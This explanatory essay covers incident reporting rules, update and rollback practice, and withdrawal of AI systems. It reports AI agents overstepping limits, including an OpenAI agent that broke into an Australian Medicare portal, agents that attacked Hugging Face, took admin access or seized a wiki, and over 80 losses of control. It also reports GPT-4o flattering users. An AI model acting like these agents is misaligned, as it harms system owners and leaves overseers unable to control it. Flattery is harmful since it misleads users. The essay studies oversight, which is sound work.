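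This reply justifies acting without a probability, but setting a threshold still requires an estimate of risk, because whoever sets it must judge that models below it are safe enough. If that judgement is wrong, a model can stay below every threshold and still cause a disaster, perhaps by a route nobody thought to test.

Developers can still quantify parts of the risk. The risk of serious misuse depends on how many people try, how often the safeguards stop them, how much the model helps those who get through, and how much harm they then do. Testing can estimate how often the safeguards work and, with a control group that has only a search engine, how much the model helps. The number of people who will try is mostly guesswork, so developers would need to report a wide range and explain which factor makes it wide.

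## Reporting failures, and updating or withdrawing a system

The order of steps after a failure matters because some steps can destroy what later ones depend on. Suppose an airline's refund agent sends one passenger's booking details to another.

1. Staff detect the failure through an alert or a complaint and confirm that it is real.
2. They contain it by stopping the agent or cutting off its access to customer records.
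3. They preserve the logs and an exact copy of the model version, instructions and tools.
4. They judge how severe the failure is, from the number of passengers and the kind of data.
5. They notify the passengers, the agent's provider and any authority that the law names.
6. Engineers look for the cause.
7. They repair the fault.
8. They retest the agent on the original case and on everything it passed before, since a repair can break something else.
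9. The airline publishes an account, so that other companies with the same agent can check theirs.

Containing a failure can conflict with preserving the evidence. An engineer who immediately rewrites an agent's instructions may stop a leak but erase the version that caused it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Restoring the previous version while keeping a full copy of the faulty one avoids the conflict.

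A provider reports a failure before investigating its cause, which can take months. Article 73 therefore lets the provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

### What counts, who must hear of it, and when

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers of the most capable models, and both use the term "critical safety incident".

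| Rule | What is reportable | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The market surveillance authority where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
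| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | In force for companies that signed |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model parameters or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
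| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Signatories to the Code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These deadlines are based on Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they signed the Code, but requires them only to report "without undue delay".

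Providers of AI tools that are themselves medical devices use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis tool is such a device, for example, its provider reports a patient's death under medical-device law. Guidance on the article was due by August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of reporting is to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

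The definitions don't fit that purpose well, because all four rules leave out most near misses. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident (or, in some cases, of its model's part in it), so a company that rarely checks its logs can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

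### 84 days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

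The dates below come mainly from government emails and messages that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. (It dates the breach to 19 June, because it was already morning in Canberra.)

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 55 |
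| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 93 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the Australian public | 98 |

Detecting the breach took longest. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

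The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse, because the company already knew whose server it was and needed no further analysis before reporting it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company then wrote to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. Services Australia passed the matter to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, but OpenAI could have contacted the centre directly in August.

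None of the four rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

- Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and this was an internal research agent on an Australian server.
- The Code has the best claim to apply. If the breach counted as serious and the unreleased model was within the Code's scope, OpenAI would have had until 17 August, but its report would have gone to Brussels.
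- SB 53 would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. If it had, the deadline would have been 27 August.
- The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, subject to much the same definition as California's.

All four send reports to a regulator or emergency office rather than to the organisation whose system the agent entered. In a breach like this one, the owner needs the warning most, because the vulnerability remains until someone fixes it.

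OpenAI's own rules had a similar gap. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which any employee can flag unintended behaviour by a model. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that complex cases have no fixed timetable. Cases that affect outsiders fall into this group, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication can be sensible while a vulnerability is open, but that is no reason to delay a private warning.

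At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

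### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also covers the Australian breaches and agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

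Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and it can't be converted to a rate without the number of test runs.

The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. It is seeking court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay at most $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

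OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs' agents have also entered outside systems, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading, as alleged, which depends on what the company said and knew. No court has ruled on these claims.

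### When an update makes a new system

Under the AI Act, any change after sale, including a repair or routine update, is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A company that makes such a change to another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

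Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen of a sepsis tool is not a substantial modification. Starting to offer the tool for children is one, unless the first assessment covered them. Retraining it on new records may also be one, so the provider has to test the new version to find out whether the change affects compliance.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This rough threshold is easy to calculate, but it's a poor guide to danger because a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

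The transitional rules may also discourage repairs. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already on sale until their design changes significantly. A vendor that redesigns an old hiring tool to fix a fault could lose the exemption and have to meet every requirement at once.

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers of medical devices seek approval for planned changes in advance, by including a predetermined change control plan in the application for the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the plan's three parts in its guidance of December 2024: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

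A sepsis vendor's plan might allow it to retrain the model once a year on records from its customers. The plan would specify the test set, which must stay separate from the training data, and the result the new version must achieve, such as detecting at least 85% of cases with no more false alarms than before. A version that falls short is not released. A change outside the plan, such as using the model for a new group of patients, may need a new application.

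Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. Neither approach suits a new general-purpose model as well, because the developer can plan the tests but can't describe the change beforehand if it doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

### Releasing in stages, and going back

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for trouble and then widens access. The expected number of harmful failures before the provider withdraws the version is

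daily uses × share of users × failure rate × days until withdrawal.

If a service has ten million uses a day, a fault that does harm once in 100,000 uses causes about 100 harmful failures a day. If the provider needs three days to notice and react, a full release causes about 300 of these failures, and a release to 1% of users causes about three. But with three expected cases, there is about a 5% chance that none occurs in those three days. A fault ten times rarer would probably not show up, so the first stage of a release has to last longer when the feared harm is rare.

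Rollback means restoring the previous version of a system. It is quick only if the provider has kept that version ready to run and the new version hasn't changed stored data in a way the old one can't read. Rollback doesn't undo actions the new version has already taken, such as sending a wrong refund.

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows that a trial with real users can miss a fault. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about half a billion people used each week. After the update, it praised users' requests as "fantastic" and agreed with dubious ideas and conspiracy theories (Forbes Ukraine, *OpenAI відкотила оновлення ChatGPT через надмірну улесливість і нещирість*, 2025). OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

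OpenAI's account of 2 May explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used for the release decision measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were favourable.

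The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured people's approval, which the model had learned to win. A longer trial would have produced the same result with greater statistical certainty. The testers' unease was the only independent evidence of the problem, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 four months later, in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT, which made going back to them harder than necessary. It restored GPT-4o for paying users after many complained. In Mint's *‘We totally screwed up’*, Sam Altman concedes that removing every older model was a mistake.

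### Withdrawing a model, or never releasing it

If no earlier version is safe enough, the provider has to withdraw the system. The AI Act requires withdrawal when a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules and can't be corrected. Withdrawal disrupts customers, who may have built their work around the system, so stopping a model is much easier before anybody depends on it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to IT Pro, the company said the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Seven weeks later, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI itself chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and no rule in the table above would have required it to.

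Withholding a model from release protects customers, but it doesn't contain the model if the company keeps running it. The agent in the Medicare case was not part of any product and did its damage from inside OpenAI. An unreleased model that exceeds its permissions therefore needs the same limits on internet access as a dangerous test, for as long as staff use it.

A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights (its learned parameters) are public. It can delete its own copy and publish a corrected version, but it can't switch off downloaded copies, which run without its servers. The European Parliament and Council accept this limit in their new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. Under the ban, a provider must correct misuse that comes to light, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

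A developer can still release such a model in stages, first offering it only through its own servers and then publishing the weights after some months of monitoring. The delay gives the developer time to find common faults. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, so it should require stronger evidence than a reversible release.

### Public records and the fear of liability

Sharing incident reports can prevent accidents, because the mistake behind one organisation's near miss often causes an accident at another. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided a hill near Washington after misunderstanding an approach clearance. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and all 92 people on board died.

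Medical devices show what can happen when the public can't see failure reports. For years the FDA let makers of some devices file summaries of malfunctions in a separate, hidden database. In 2016 the public database held 84 reports on surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000, as Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019. Surgeons who checked the public database would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The FDA then ended the programme and opened the old records.

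Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely largely on press reports, so they miss what companies keep to themselves. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026 and chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI firms have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers found them.

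Companies have reason to hesitate to report failures, because a report can become evidence against them. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, though the disclosure may not have been voluntary, since his office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

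Experience in aviation suggests that people report far more failures when they are protected from punishment. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and generally protected the controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports to its air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. The United States has had a similar scheme since 1976. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects the reports and removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

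But these schemes protect individual pilots and controllers, whereas an AI developer is a company that decides how much to spend on safety. Freeing it from liability in return for a report would remove one of its reasons to prevent the incident. In American aviation, the protection also doesn't cover accidents. Public investigators examine those and publish their findings. Victims can still sue for damages, although courts cannot admit the investigators' report as evidence.

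AI regulators could divide incidents in the same way. Near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, would go into a confidential system that publishes them without names. Breaches and injuries would go on a public record once the affected system was secure, with no immunity for the harm. SB 53 exempts even the serious reports from public-records requests. It provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027, which could show trends but wouldn't tell a hospital whether its supplier's model had failed elsewhere.

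Keeping reports confidential will not persuade developers to file them if not reporting costs less. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Requiring every developer to report would also partly address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, because the company that reports most would no longer look like the only one with something to report.
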